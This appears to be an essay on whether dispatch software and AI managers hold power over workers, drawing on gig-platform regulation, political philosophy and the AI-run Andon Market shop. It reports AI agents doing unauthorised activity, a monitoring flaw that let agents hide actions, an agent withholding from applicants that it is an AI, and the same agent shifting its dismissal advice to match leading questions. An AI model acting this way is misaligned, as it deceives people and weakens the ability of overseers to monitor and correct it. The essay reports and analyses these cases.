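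In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a rider, died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Foodinho. An employee disabled his account, and the system automatically sent him its message for deactivated riders. The authority investigated and found in its November 2024 order that Foodinho had not significantly changed how it handled riders' data since 2021. It fined the company €5 million and again told it to provide human review by staff with the training and freedom to disregard the algorithm.

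Foodinho didn't contest the order and paid half the fine, as Italian rules allow, which came to about €68 for each of the 36,545 riders active in 2022. It also asked for more time because the changes were technically complex. The authority extended the main deadline from 60 days to 150, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Foodinho thus still hadn't introduced the right to human review more than three years after the authority told it, in 2021, to do so within months.

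Foodinho removed one part of the system faster. In July 2023, inspectors found that the platform attached a fixed rating to each rider, which Foodinho said it hadn't known about. It had removed the rating by 10 January 2024. Garante Privacy treated the ignorance as gross negligence. A company can't exercise its right to withdraw a feature it doesn't know exists, and Foodinho learned about this one from an inspector.

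In February 2026 Foodinho came under judicial supervision, a court measure that affects how a company is run, during an investigation into alleged exploitation of its riders. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency, says investigators found average pay of €2.50 a delivery. Within four months the company had agreed to raise its minimum pay from €10 to €14 an hour from 1 June. *Glovo, rider's situation improves* (Monaci, 2026) estimates that this gives each rider about €200 more a month for the same work. For every 10,000 riders who get the increase, Foodinho pays an extra €2 million a month, close to the whole reduced fine. So the company could make an expensive change quickly once it was under court supervision. It could also have left, as Uber did after an earlier case of this kind (Monaci, *Glovo under investigation for forced labour*, 2026).

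The data authority can also act fast when it only has to stop something. On 9–12 February 2026, its inspectors visited an Amazon warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, with about 1,822 employees. Software there prompted managers when it was time to talk to a worker returning from absence, and the managers typed up notes. Some of the notes recorded illnesses, a relative's brain tumour, or support for a strike. Twelve days after the visit ended, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) immediately barred Amazon from using these notes and gave it a week to check its other sites. The prompts could continue. Amazon could comply without building anything, whereas Foodinho had to set up a process and staff it.

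Regulators can also lower M by putting pressure on a whole industry. In the five-year example, suppose every rival also had to give up automated dispatch. Customers could not switch to a faster competitor, and the lost profit might fall from £600,000 to £150,000. Withdrawal would then cost £550,000 in total, so a company certain to lose its £600,000 case would withdraw the software.

In December 2024, during a campaign by Chinese regulators against the misuse of algorithms (Jiang, 2024), the delivery company Meituan said it would replace fines for late riders with a points system by the end of 2025. The points system already covered one class of rider in 80 cities, according to TechNode (2024). Sixth Tone reports that a pilot begun in Quanzhou the same month had reached 22 cities by August 2025, and that in September Meituan's competitor Ele.me signed an agreement with riders to phase out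 fines as well. With both companies dropping fines, neither had to worry for long that the other would keep them and deliver faster. But riders' reaction was mixed, according to China Daily, and late riders could still lose points.

### AI developers that stopped their own systems

In 2026 some companies that build the most advanced AI had to decide whether to stop their own systems. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

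OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company paused again in September, for the second time in three months. Late that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, after it failed safety tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

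Both stops were temporary. Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access for the models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap at nearly two months. The financial cost is hard to estimate, but OpenAI lost weeks of training and delayed a product while competing hard with Anthropic for business customers.

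OpenAI has since made stopping easier. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that must give permission before a model produces any output for a research task. Once someone decides to stop a task, the model halts within 35 seconds. If the central system fails, the most advanced research models can't run until it is back. But METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found flaws in the safeguards, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

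Being able to stop software doesn't give anyone a reason to stop it. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and competition. That is the outlet's interpretation, but it fits the condition, since every extra week adds to M.

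OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on a common limit to their models' abilities until they can monitor the models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that this is only a proposal and that no company has signed up to it. If companies did sign up, each would lose less by waiting, much as Meituan risked less by dropping its fines once Ele.me was dropping them too.

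These cases show that owners could still stop a very capable system with losses they could bear. But GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers yet, and no company had laid off its dispatchers because of it, so there was almost nothing to undo. If thousands of firms had already been running their work on the model, withdrawing it would have been more like the right-hand column of the table.

### When nobody can afford to use the right

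A right to withdraw software is evidence of human authority because the owners would presumably use it if they disliked the software's orders enough. If replacing the software cost £200,000, they would have to dislike its orders moderately, and if it cost £1 million, a good deal more, but the software would be under human control in both cases. If Nadia's company makes £3 million a year and keeps a system that treats couriers badly because replacing it would cost £1 million, its directors have chosen to keep the money rather than treat the couriers better.

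The position changes when withdrawing the software would cost the company everything it has. Suppose the company is worth £5 million. It can't lose more than that, so H can't exceed £5 million, whatever the software does. Once S + M reaches the same figure, no lawsuit, strike or scandal could make withdrawal worthwhile. The directors would keep the software whether they approved of its orders or hated them. From then on, keeping it is no evidence that they are in charge, even though they have the same legal right to withdraw it as on the day they bought it.

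A company that would collapse without its dispatch program might still be in charge if it can change the program, for example to raise pay to £5 a trip or stop closing accounts at 4.60. The program's orders would meet the definition of machine authority only if the company lost the power to change the program as well as the power to remove it. This is more likely with a trained model that has no λ to adjust, though its owners could in principle retrain it. A court might also step in, as in Milan, in which case people other than the software's owners would have the final say.

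Depending on a tool is different from obeying it, so some would object that none of this amounts to authority. A hospital can't do without electricity, but its surgeons don't take orders from the power station. The objection is right about the company, whose directors may be helpless without their dispatch program but don't get their instructions from it. Nadia does, so her case is closer to that of a train driver with a timetable. The railway couldn't run for a day without the timetable, and drivers leave at the times it lists, but the authority belongs to the planners, who can rewrite it.

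If the planners all retired and nobody else could draw up a timetable, the drivers would be following instructions that no living person could revise. It would be odd to call the timetable their boss, since it can't respond to a driver who ignores it, but equally odd to say that the planners were still in charge. It would be harder to deny that a dispatch program was a boss if nobody could change or replace it, because it would keep issuing new orders every few seconds and closing the accounts of couriers who fell short.

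## Owners, machines or markets: what can hold power over workers

A dispatch program that nobody could change or replace would be hard to call a tool, but it might still not have power over Nadia in the way a boss does. A flood, for example, can stop her working for a week without having that kind of power. Many writers, from Marx onwards, have held that only people and their organisations have power over workers, and that machinery is a tool for exercising it. Others think that a sufficiently capable program could have such power too. Some of Marx's later readers have argued that neither the owners nor their machines are really in charge, because competition determines what a company has to do.

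### The owners behind the machine

In the 1810s, English textile workers broke machines that threatened their jobs. Half a century later, in chapter 15 of the first volume of *Capital*, Karl Marx wrote that workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from its use by capital, and to attack the use instead. A machine that doubles output could halve the working day. Marx argued that machines had lengthened it, because owners wanted the machines they had paid for to run for as many hours as possible.

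Marx thought that workers who blamed the machine were partly right. In the same chapter he compared two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for factories. In one, workers tend a system of machines. In the other, the factory is a vast automaton, and the workers are parts of it, subordinate to the force that drives it. Marx thought the first could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, while the second applied to its use by capital. A worker who felt that the machine was in charge had therefore noticed something real about her factory, but it need not be true of a factory under different ownership.

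Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a related warning in 1950 in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. A reviewer of his earlier work had imagined a machine that could govern a country. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. He was more worried that a person or a small group would use machines, "helpless by themselves", to gain more control over everyone else. In 1960 he also warned that people might start a machine and be unable to step in before it did something they didn't want.

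Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, make the case against the owners in the terms of republicanism. This tradition in political philosophy, which has nothing to do with the American party, treats freedom as the absence of domination. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices in ways the other can't control.
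2. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as interference, even if the worker chooses that option anyway.
3. Bosses control what workers know about the job, decide who does which task and how, and assess, reward and punish the work. Workers can't control how bosses use these powers.
4. On ride-hailing and delivery platforms, algorithms exercise these powers directly, without a person interpreting the instructions.
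5. Owners and managers chose the algorithms and keep them running, so the powers still belong to the company and not to the software.
6. Owners and managers therefore dominate the workers by means of the algorithms.

They add that software makes the domination worse because it can change a courier's options more often and in finer detail than a human supervisor could. For instance, if refusing the noodle delivery would have moved Nadia down the queue for the next job, the company interfered with her choice even though she accepted.

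Other republicans reject the third step. As Muldoon and Raekstad acknowledge, Philip Pettit and Robert Taylor think that workers can have considerable control over their work under conditions such as open and competitive markets or a basic income, since a courier who can afford to leave doesn't have to put up with much. In *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work*, Tom O'Shea replies to this kind of argument with the idea of structural domination, which he takes from the political theorist Alex Gourevitch. A worker who can leave any particular employer may still have to work for one of them, because employers as a group own what she needs to earn a living. O'Shea quotes the writer Ivor Southwood, who compared such a worker to a prisoner whose jailer throws him the keys to several identical cells.

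The strength of this reply depends on how alike the cells are. If Nadia could start on Monday at a firm that doesn't use ratings, the threat of losing her account would give the platform much less power over her. But if every platform in the city closes accounts at a rating of 4.60, her right to leave gives her little protection. The third step is therefore partly an empirical claim about the local labour market, and it is probably true of more couriers than programmers.

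The fifth step matters most here because it denies that the software holds power. One argument for it comes from worker-owned platform co-operatives. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has dispatch software that uses couriers' locations to match them with orders and plan their routes, much as the big platforms do. But members can decide together what the software should aim for and how long a delivery should take. If dispatch software dominated people by its nature, it would dominate these members too. Muldoon and Raekstad present this as a possibility and don't claim to have measured how free the members are. They also warn that managers could come to dominate members who don't use their votes.

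Muldoon and Raekstad themselves raise the hardest case for the fifth step, which comes from the political theorist Gwilym David Blunt. He imagined a legislator who sets up a regime run by automata and dies soon afterwards. Muldoon and Raekstad count this as algorithmic domination but decline to say whether anything other than an agent can dominate. They argue that even a workplace system that ran with almost no human help would be a case of people dominating people, because what matters morally is that the bosses chose it and continue to sustain it.

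Whoever chooses a system usually also sustains it, but the legislator chose his and, once dead, can no longer sustain it. On the day he dies, his subjects get the same orders, under the same penalties, and have no more say than the day before. If domination requires a living dominator, his death freed them from it, which is implausible. If it doesn't, domination can outlast the owners, and identifying who installed the software doesn't show that those people still hold the power.

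O'Shea's version avoids some of this difficulty. He grants that human managers may rarely intervene in platform work, but argues that they keep "second-order control", the ability to change the algorithm. The boss is still there, he writes, wearing "the mask of the machine". This is true of Nadia's company, whose directors could scrap the ratings. It would stop being true if they could no longer change the program, so the claim that owners hold the power has to be checked for each company.

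### Managers and owners

Muldoon and Raekstad refer to both owners and managers as "bosses". In the 1930s, many Americans doubted that the two still belonged in one group. Owners had delegated decisions to managers, and people wondered whether the managers had taken over, much as they now wonder about software.

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined who could in practice choose the boards of the 200 largest American companies outside banking. The Pennsylvania Railroad's largest shareholder had about a third of one per cent of the shares, so no owner could outvote the others, and the existing managers in effect picked the board that was supposed to supervise them.

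| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Its managers | 44% | 58% |
| Holders of a minority of shares, through a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Holders of a large minority of shares | 23% | 14% |
| Holders of a majority of shares | 5% | 2% |
| Private owners with nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | Negligible |

The legal devices included chains of companies that owned one another and non-voting shares. Only 11% of the companies had an owner or group of owners with more than half the shares.

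James Burnham, a former Trotskyist, went further in *The Managerial Revolution* in 1941. He thought that managers were becoming the new ruling class in the United States, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. He rejected the idea that ownership had separated from control. He argued that to own something is to control it, so if managers had control, they had become the owners, and the shareholders' title was a fiction. Burnham expected Germany to win the war and capitalism to disappear fairly soon. George Orwell, reviewing his work in 1946, observed that Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening would continue.

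Berle and Means's figures had problems too. In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out that they had firm evidence of management control for only 22% of the companies and presumed it for the others. Robert Larner, an economist, had repeated the count for 1963 and found management control at about 84%, but large shareholders are easy to miss when they hold their shares through trusts, relatives and other companies. In 2009 the economist Clifford Holderness found that 96% of a representative sample of American public companies had at least one shareholder with 5% or more.

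It is also unclear how much management control changed what companies did. In a 1983 article, the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland re-examined the companies of the 1930s and found little sign that it affected profits or executives' pay. If so, managers may have taken over the decisions but still pursued much the same goal as the owners. Burnham did not allow for this, because he treated whoever made the decisions as the ruler.

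Berle and Means's own standard is more useful for judging software. They asked who chose the people at the top of a company, rather than who made its daily decisions. By that standard, Nadia's dispatch program has displaced nobody. It may decide a thousand cases in a morning, but it has no influence over who sits on the board, and the board can replace it. The managers of 1932 also had salaries and careers to protect, which gave them reasons to resist being replaced. A program would need some similar reason before the comparison became alarming.

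### What would make software an agent

If managers could displace owners, it was partly because managers are agents, in the philosophers' sense of beings that act on goals. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an agent. It has states that represent how things are, it has states that represent how it would like things to be, and it can act on its surroundings to bring about what it would like, given how it represents things. List's example is going to the kitchen because he believes there is tea there and wants some.

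These conditions don't require a body or consciousness. List argues that companies meet them, because social scientists can't explain what a company does without attributing goals to it. Nobody needs to attribute a goal to the pedestrians in a street as a group. He thinks some AI systems also meet the conditions, and that weaker ones may be better seen as advanced tools.

This view of companies complicates the argument that owners hold the power. Muldoon and Raekstad call the owners and managers a group agent, citing a book by List and Pettit. But List insists that what a group agent does is not automatically what its members do. In his view, the party that closed Nadia's account was already an artificial agent, made of people and rules, and showing which members were responsible would take further evidence. Wiener had earlier made a similar point, describing corporations as machines of flesh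 and blood. The company's authority is still human in the sense that concerns Nadia, because its directors and shareholders can make it act differently.

List also argues that an AI system's agency need not reduce to that of its builders, just as parents shape a child but don't perform the actions that child takes as an adult. The analogy is imperfect because engineers at DoorDash could change what their dispatch policy optimized for by changing two weights and retraining it, while parents have no such control over an adult child's goals.

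Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This test doesn't require looking for beliefs and desires inside a machine. A rock blocking a pipe stops water well, but it isn't an agent by this test because it wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with a probability of

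0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with a probability of 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that has had the chance to learn this will start going left, and that change marks it as an agent. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done equally well before the cheese moved.

The rule that closed Nadia's account fails this test. Suppose the company adopted it to improve the service, but the couriers who replace the dismissed ones turn out to be slower. The rule would keep closing accounts at 4.59 even though each closure now makes the service worse. The manager who set it would drop it if she found out. Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat the same way. It wouldn't adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known,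 so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

More surprisingly, a trained dispatcher may also fail to count as an agent. A policy might learn to put more weight on speed when a restaurant has many orders waiting. Restaurants might then notice that couriers arrive quickly, and wait to start cooking until one is at the door. Putting more weight on speed would no longer get the food out sooner, but a policy frozen after training would keep doing it. Retraining would correct this. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent, and usually not the frozen policy it produces.

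Lyft's dispatcher is different because it keeps learning while it works. If trips to a suburb stop leading to further fares, it sends fewer drivers there without an engineer having to notice the problem. For changes like this, it seems to pass the test by itself.

Applying the test to a language model that manages couriers takes some interpretation, because the model can read messages even if its weights are as frozen as the other policy's. Kenton and colleagues say that humans are easy cases partly because one can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. If a director wrote to the model that the replacement couriers were slower, it might stop closing accounts that afternoon. A model that responded sensibly to many such messages without retraining would look like an agent.

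A sceptic could answer that the model has followed one fixed policy throughout and only received different text. The test can't settle this, because its result depends on which variables the analyst includes. The policy hasn't changed if the director's message counts as one of the model's inputs, but it has if the analyst leaves the message out and compares only the effects of closing accounts with what the model does. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables are included. In practice, the source of the information matters, because a model that detects that the new couriers are slow depends less on the director than one that needs her email to learn it.

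Their method can also identify an agent's final goal. Suppose a dispatch system shortens pickups. An experimenter could break the link between short pickups and completed trips, then let the system adapt. If it stops shortening pickups, they were only a means to another goal. For the dispatch systems in the companies' own papers, the final goal would presumably be the reward that the staff chose. Such a system can be an agent and still pursue only the company's goal.

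If the dispatcher is an agent, the first step of Muldoon and Raekstad's argument suggests that it might have power over Nadia, the courier. They define domination by what the worker can't control, and Nadia can't control the dispatcher, even if others can. A depot supervisor could dominate her even though the company dominates him. Their definition seems to allow the dispatcher the same position, as a second dominator working for the company.

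The best objection to this is that a supervisor can use his position for himself. He can give the good shifts to a friend, or go easy on Nadia because he likes her. The dispatcher only optimizes the reward that the company gave it, so calling it a separate dominator adds little to saying that the company dominates Nadia. That seems right as long as the company can change the reward. If it no longer could, only the dispatcher's adjustments would determine what happened to her.

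Calling software an agent need not excuse its owners. List says that people share responsibility for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. Where their responsibility doesn't fully account for the harm, he proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has taken on the liability. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult to build. Assigned liability would probably help a courier who has lost her income more than moral software would, because a company, unlike a dispatch program, can pay her compensation.

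### How a program differs from a person as a boss

Even if the company holds all the power, working under its software may be worse than working under its staff. Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, argues that working under software makes people less free because they can no longer foresee the results of their choices. He imagines a diner who always orders the healthiest dish to improve her health, but the kitchen sends out something at random. Although she can order whatever she likes from the menu, her choices do nothing for her health.

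According to Donoghue, software causes this problem in two ways. Programs that learn from data are hard to predict, and those that cope better with unfamiliar situations are often even harder to predict. They also lack the social understanding that lets people anticipate one another. An employee can tell that her manager is in a bad mood and wait to ask for a day off. She can also expect some leniency after a death in the family, even if the handbook doesn't mention it. Explanations from the software help only a little, because they usually come after the decision, and the system may have changed by the time she could use them.

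One of the couriers he interviewed worked a first shift in central London for Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app, and took about a dozen parcels back to the depot to avoid ringing people's doorbells at night. The next day, the courier received an apparently automated email saying that Amazon expected couriers to deliver every parcel. The courier replied that it had been a first shift and got much the same answer. Most human managers would at least have understood the excuse.

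Deactivation can affect drivers well beyond work. Donoghue cites a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in which two in three had lost access to their accounts at least temporarily. About 18% reported losing a car after a deactivation, and 12% a home. Two organisations that campaign for drivers ran the survey, so its respondents may have fared worse than most drivers, but it helps explain why drivers would want to know which choices put their accounts at risk.

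Donoghue's comparison mixes the effect of software with the effect of the contract. The workers with human managers were employees. Their union had negotiated limits on discipline, and they could challenge an unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal. Those managed by algorithms were self-employed, and British law lets only employees claim unfair dismissal. A self-employed courier with a human dispatcher might also lose her work without warning, and an employee dismissed by software could still go to a tribunal. He recognises that platforms combine algorithmic management with self-employment, but he can't separate their effects using his interviews.

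Software is not always the less predictable boss, either. Nadia could have worked out on Thursday that one bad score would take her below 4.60, whereas a supervisor might have sacked her for a remark about his shoes. Her problem was that she could do nothing about a slow kitchen. The social difference may be shrinking too. Donoghue says that algorithms inherently cannot take account of a worker's explanation, but a language model can read the courier's email and respond to its contents. The company may still not let the model excuse the parcels.

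Donoghue's argument is therefore stronger as an account of what workers lose when a supervisor is replaced than as evidence about who is in charge. Muldoon and Raekstad agree that workers lose something. They point out that managers who deal with workers in person sometimes compromise, and they expect bosses to use the same power more harshly when software keeps bosses and workers apart.

### When competition compels the owners

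Co-operatives both support and weaken the case that owners hold power over workers. Muldoon and Raekstad quote Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist revolutionary, who argued that competitors force workers who own a business to act as capitalists towards themselves, and that a co-operative that puts its members first will eventually fail.

Suppose each member of a couriers' co-operative makes three deliveries an hour. Customers pay £5 per delivery and each delivery costs 50p to make, so members earn £13.50 an hour. A rival then buys software that sends couriers out with two orders at once, and the rival lowers its fee to £4, so the co-operative has to respond.

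| What the co-operative does | Deliveries an hour | Fee | Members' hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its fee and loses half its orders | 1.5 | £5.00 | £6.75 |
| Matches the fee and works as before | 3 | £4.00 | £10.50 |
| Matches the fee and buys the same software | 4 | £4.00 | £14.00 |

The members sensibly vote for the software, and for a while they are better off. Then other platforms buy it too, and the usual fee falls to £3.50. The members now earn £12 an hour for four deliveries instead of three. They have no boss, the software does what they asked, and it would be odd to say that they are dominating themselves.

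The historian Moishe Postone built a theory on processes like this in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). He argued that the most basic form of domination under capitalism is impersonal pressure created by people's own activity, such as the pressure to produce as much in an hour as everyone else does, rather than the rule of one group over another. A business that becomes more productive gains only until its competitors catch up, and then the faster pace is the new minimum. Postone called this a treadmill. He described it in terms of labour time, not prices, but the couriers' example has the same pattern.

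*Mute Compulsion*, by the philosopher Søren Mau, takes its title from Marx's phrase for the economic pressure that keeps people at work without anyone using force. Mau distinguishes this power from violence and ideology. It works through people's surroundings, because they can get food and housing only through the market. He agrees with Postone that companies as well as workers are subject to competition. But he gives more weight to class, since workers have to find an employer to live, while the owners they depend on face a different and usually more comfortable kind of pressure.

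On this view, it matters less than it seems whether Nadia's boss is a person or a machine. If the directors replaced the software with kind supervisors, a cheaper platform might put the company out of business. If they resigned, their successors would face the same competitors. The finding that companies under managers behaved much like those under owners is what one would expect if competition left both groups little choice, but also if the managers simply wanted to please the shareholders.

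Traditional republicans reply that domination requires a dominator. Pettit holds that this must be an agent, such as a company or a state, rather than a mere system. A recession may leave Nadia with fewer options than a spiteful supervisor would, but it has no will and can't single her out, and she can't placate it or ask it for a reason. Treating the two alike would ignore a difference that matters to workers, most of whom would rather lose a job to a recession than to somebody's whim.

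Gourevitch's account of structural domination, which O'Shea adopts, lies between these positions. It holds that the owners of productive property dominate workers, but that no particular owner dominates a worker who has yet to choose an employer. This describes Nadia's position in the labour market quite well. It is less convincing for the co-operative, where the pressure came as much from customers who preferred a £4 fee as from the owners of rival firms.

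The less choice competition leaves the owners, the more it excuses them. Suppose Nadia's platform makes a profit of £3 million a year on four million deliveries. Paying couriers 25p more per delivery would cost £1 million. If customers and competitors behaved as before, the company would still make £2 million, so its directors could raise the pay and have decided not to. A platform with the same number of deliveries and a profit of £200,000 could add only 5p per delivery, which would use up its whole profit. Its directors have the same legal powers but much less control over what happens to their couriers.

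Real companies seem to differ in the same way. Uber came to keep more money from each hour its British drivers spent on trips, which suggests that competition had not forced its decisions. Foodinho raised pay soon after coming under judicial supervision, so the market had probably not fixed its old rate either. A small co-operative competing with both might have been unable to raise pay, even if every member had voted for it.

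## A shop with an AI manager

Since 1 April 2026 an AI agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a small boutique in San Francisco. The shop's owner, a start-up called Andon Labs, never expected it to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Competition therefore explains little about how the shop treats its staff. In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee over repeated lateness. As far as the lab knew, no AI boss had fired a human before. Luna does much more of a manager's job than Nadia's app does, so the four questions are harder to answer here.

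### What the lab handed over

Andon Labs, which Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the company took a three-year lease on the shop at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna also has email, a phone line and images from the shop's security cameras. Customers order by picking up a wired telephone and talking to Luna.

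Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and chose the stock, which includes candles, games and a book on the dangers of AI. It also advertised for staff. About a hundred people applied, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*ИИ научился увольнять*, 2026). Luna interviewed about twenty of them over Google Meet with its camera off, for five to fifteen minutes each, and offered some of them work after a single call. It turned down computer science students because they had never worked in a shop. Sometimes it didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, reasoning that telling them would put good candidates off.

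Some of its mistakes were odd. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on the shop floor. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in.

The lab kept several kinds of control. It is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes its promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which the lab added "For now." The $100,000 limits what Luna can spend, although the lease alone commits the lab to $270,000. A monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. People at the lab can then step in through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Petersson said they would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

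### How the employee lost the job

Luna wrote a staff handbook after someone asked whether the shop had any basic workplace rules, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, which quotes the conversation logs. Three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to fewer hours or dismissal. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising another outlet's report, dates the handbook to six days before the hiring.

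Luna then lost track of the handbook. The text still existed, but an agent like Luna works from a limited amount of material at a time, and IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* explains that information sometimes drops out. At a rate of 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, the employee would have reached three by about the fourth shift. One Sunday, working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. When the employee wrote that they would be in at 10:45, Luna replied that it was "no problem at all" and told them not to speed. They clocked in at 11:08.

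Eventually people at the lab raised the matter with Luna. Its proposals changed with what they told it and asked it.

| What the lab told or asked Luna | What Luna proposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the lateness | No warning |
| Search your memory for the handbook | A verbal warning |
| Formal conversations have already taken place; is this person a good fit? | Dismissal |

With the verbal warning, Luna wrote "I don't think we're at termination today", because it had no earlier formal step on file. It added that it was ready to go further if the lab saw a reason to. After recommending dismissal, it advised giving the news in a conversation, which in practice meant that a human would give it. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

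In another incident, the employee told Luna during a shift that they were heading out, and the camera showed the shop open and empty. Luna reported this to "the Board", its name for the people at the lab, as further support for "the separation already greenlit". So even in Luna's own records, the dismissal needed approval.

The published accounts disagree about the warnings. The Next Web says that Luna had been issuing them for months and had arranged extra training, and Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, also mentions repeated warnings. This is hard to reconcile with the log, in which Luna found no warnings on file. Either people at the lab had held the formal conversations, and so were already doing part of Luna's job, or Luna had held them and lost the record.

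They also disagree about which version of Claude was in use. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, but the lab's own announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, names Opus 4.8, and the lab is more likely to be right. The lab has changed models since, so Sonnet may have been an earlier one. A newer model didn't make Luna stricter. In July, after the dismissal, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 when an employee said they would be half an hour late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe". The shop opened 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue".

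The most important uncertainty is how much the lab steered the recommendation. LobsterBlog, a commentary site drawing on TIME magazine's report, says that someone at the lab asked a leading question, and that Luna complied only once it was clear that the lab wanted a dismissal. A more innocent explanation is that the lab had told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place, and the handbook allows dismissal for lateness that continues after a warning. A careful human supervisor might also have changed their mind after hearing this.

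The lab replayed the case with seven leading AI models and said that most would have made the same decision. If the replay included the lab's questions, the models may have agreed because the attendance record was bad, or because they all tend to give the answer that a question suggests. The lab could test this by showing them the same record and asking whether the employee deserved another chance. If they still recommended dismissal, the lab's wording probably mattered little.

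### The four questions

The staff have contracts with Andon Labs, so an instruction from Luna binds them as a depot supervisor's would. Fear of punishment seems to add little, because the lab guarantees their pay and Luna rarely objected to anything. Belief seems to add less. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a part-time worker who had been at the shop from the start said the job was the easiest he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal hadn't unsettled him. He had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with, and was more concerned that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably. He is only one worker, but his description doesn't suggest that Luna had much power over him.

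The dismissal also put two of Luna's own statements in conflict. The handbook penalised unexcused lateness, but Luna had repeatedly excused the employee in writing. An employee relying on those messages had little reason to worry, even though the handbook made dismissal likely. People at the lab decided which counted. Petersson called the firing warranted, citing the clearly stated policy. If Luna had had the final say, the late arrivals it had excused could hardly have counted against the employee afterwards.

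On the second question, the lab set the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted it would do so within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The founders were right, as the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV. Five months' rent is $37,500, which could account for nearly all of the $38,814 drop if Luna pays it from this account. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, shows an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet. If this is the same balance, the shop has been losing money faster since August.

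The lab has aims that don't depend on the shop's sales. Petersson told NBC that the purpose was to learn how to build more ethical systems, Moneywise reports, and the lab works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on testing and deploying AI. According to Key4biz's *Andon Market*, the lab has said it expects a future of AI-run businesses, though it doesn't want one, and would rather be among those monitoring it. Its recruitment page, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, is more enthusiastic and advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

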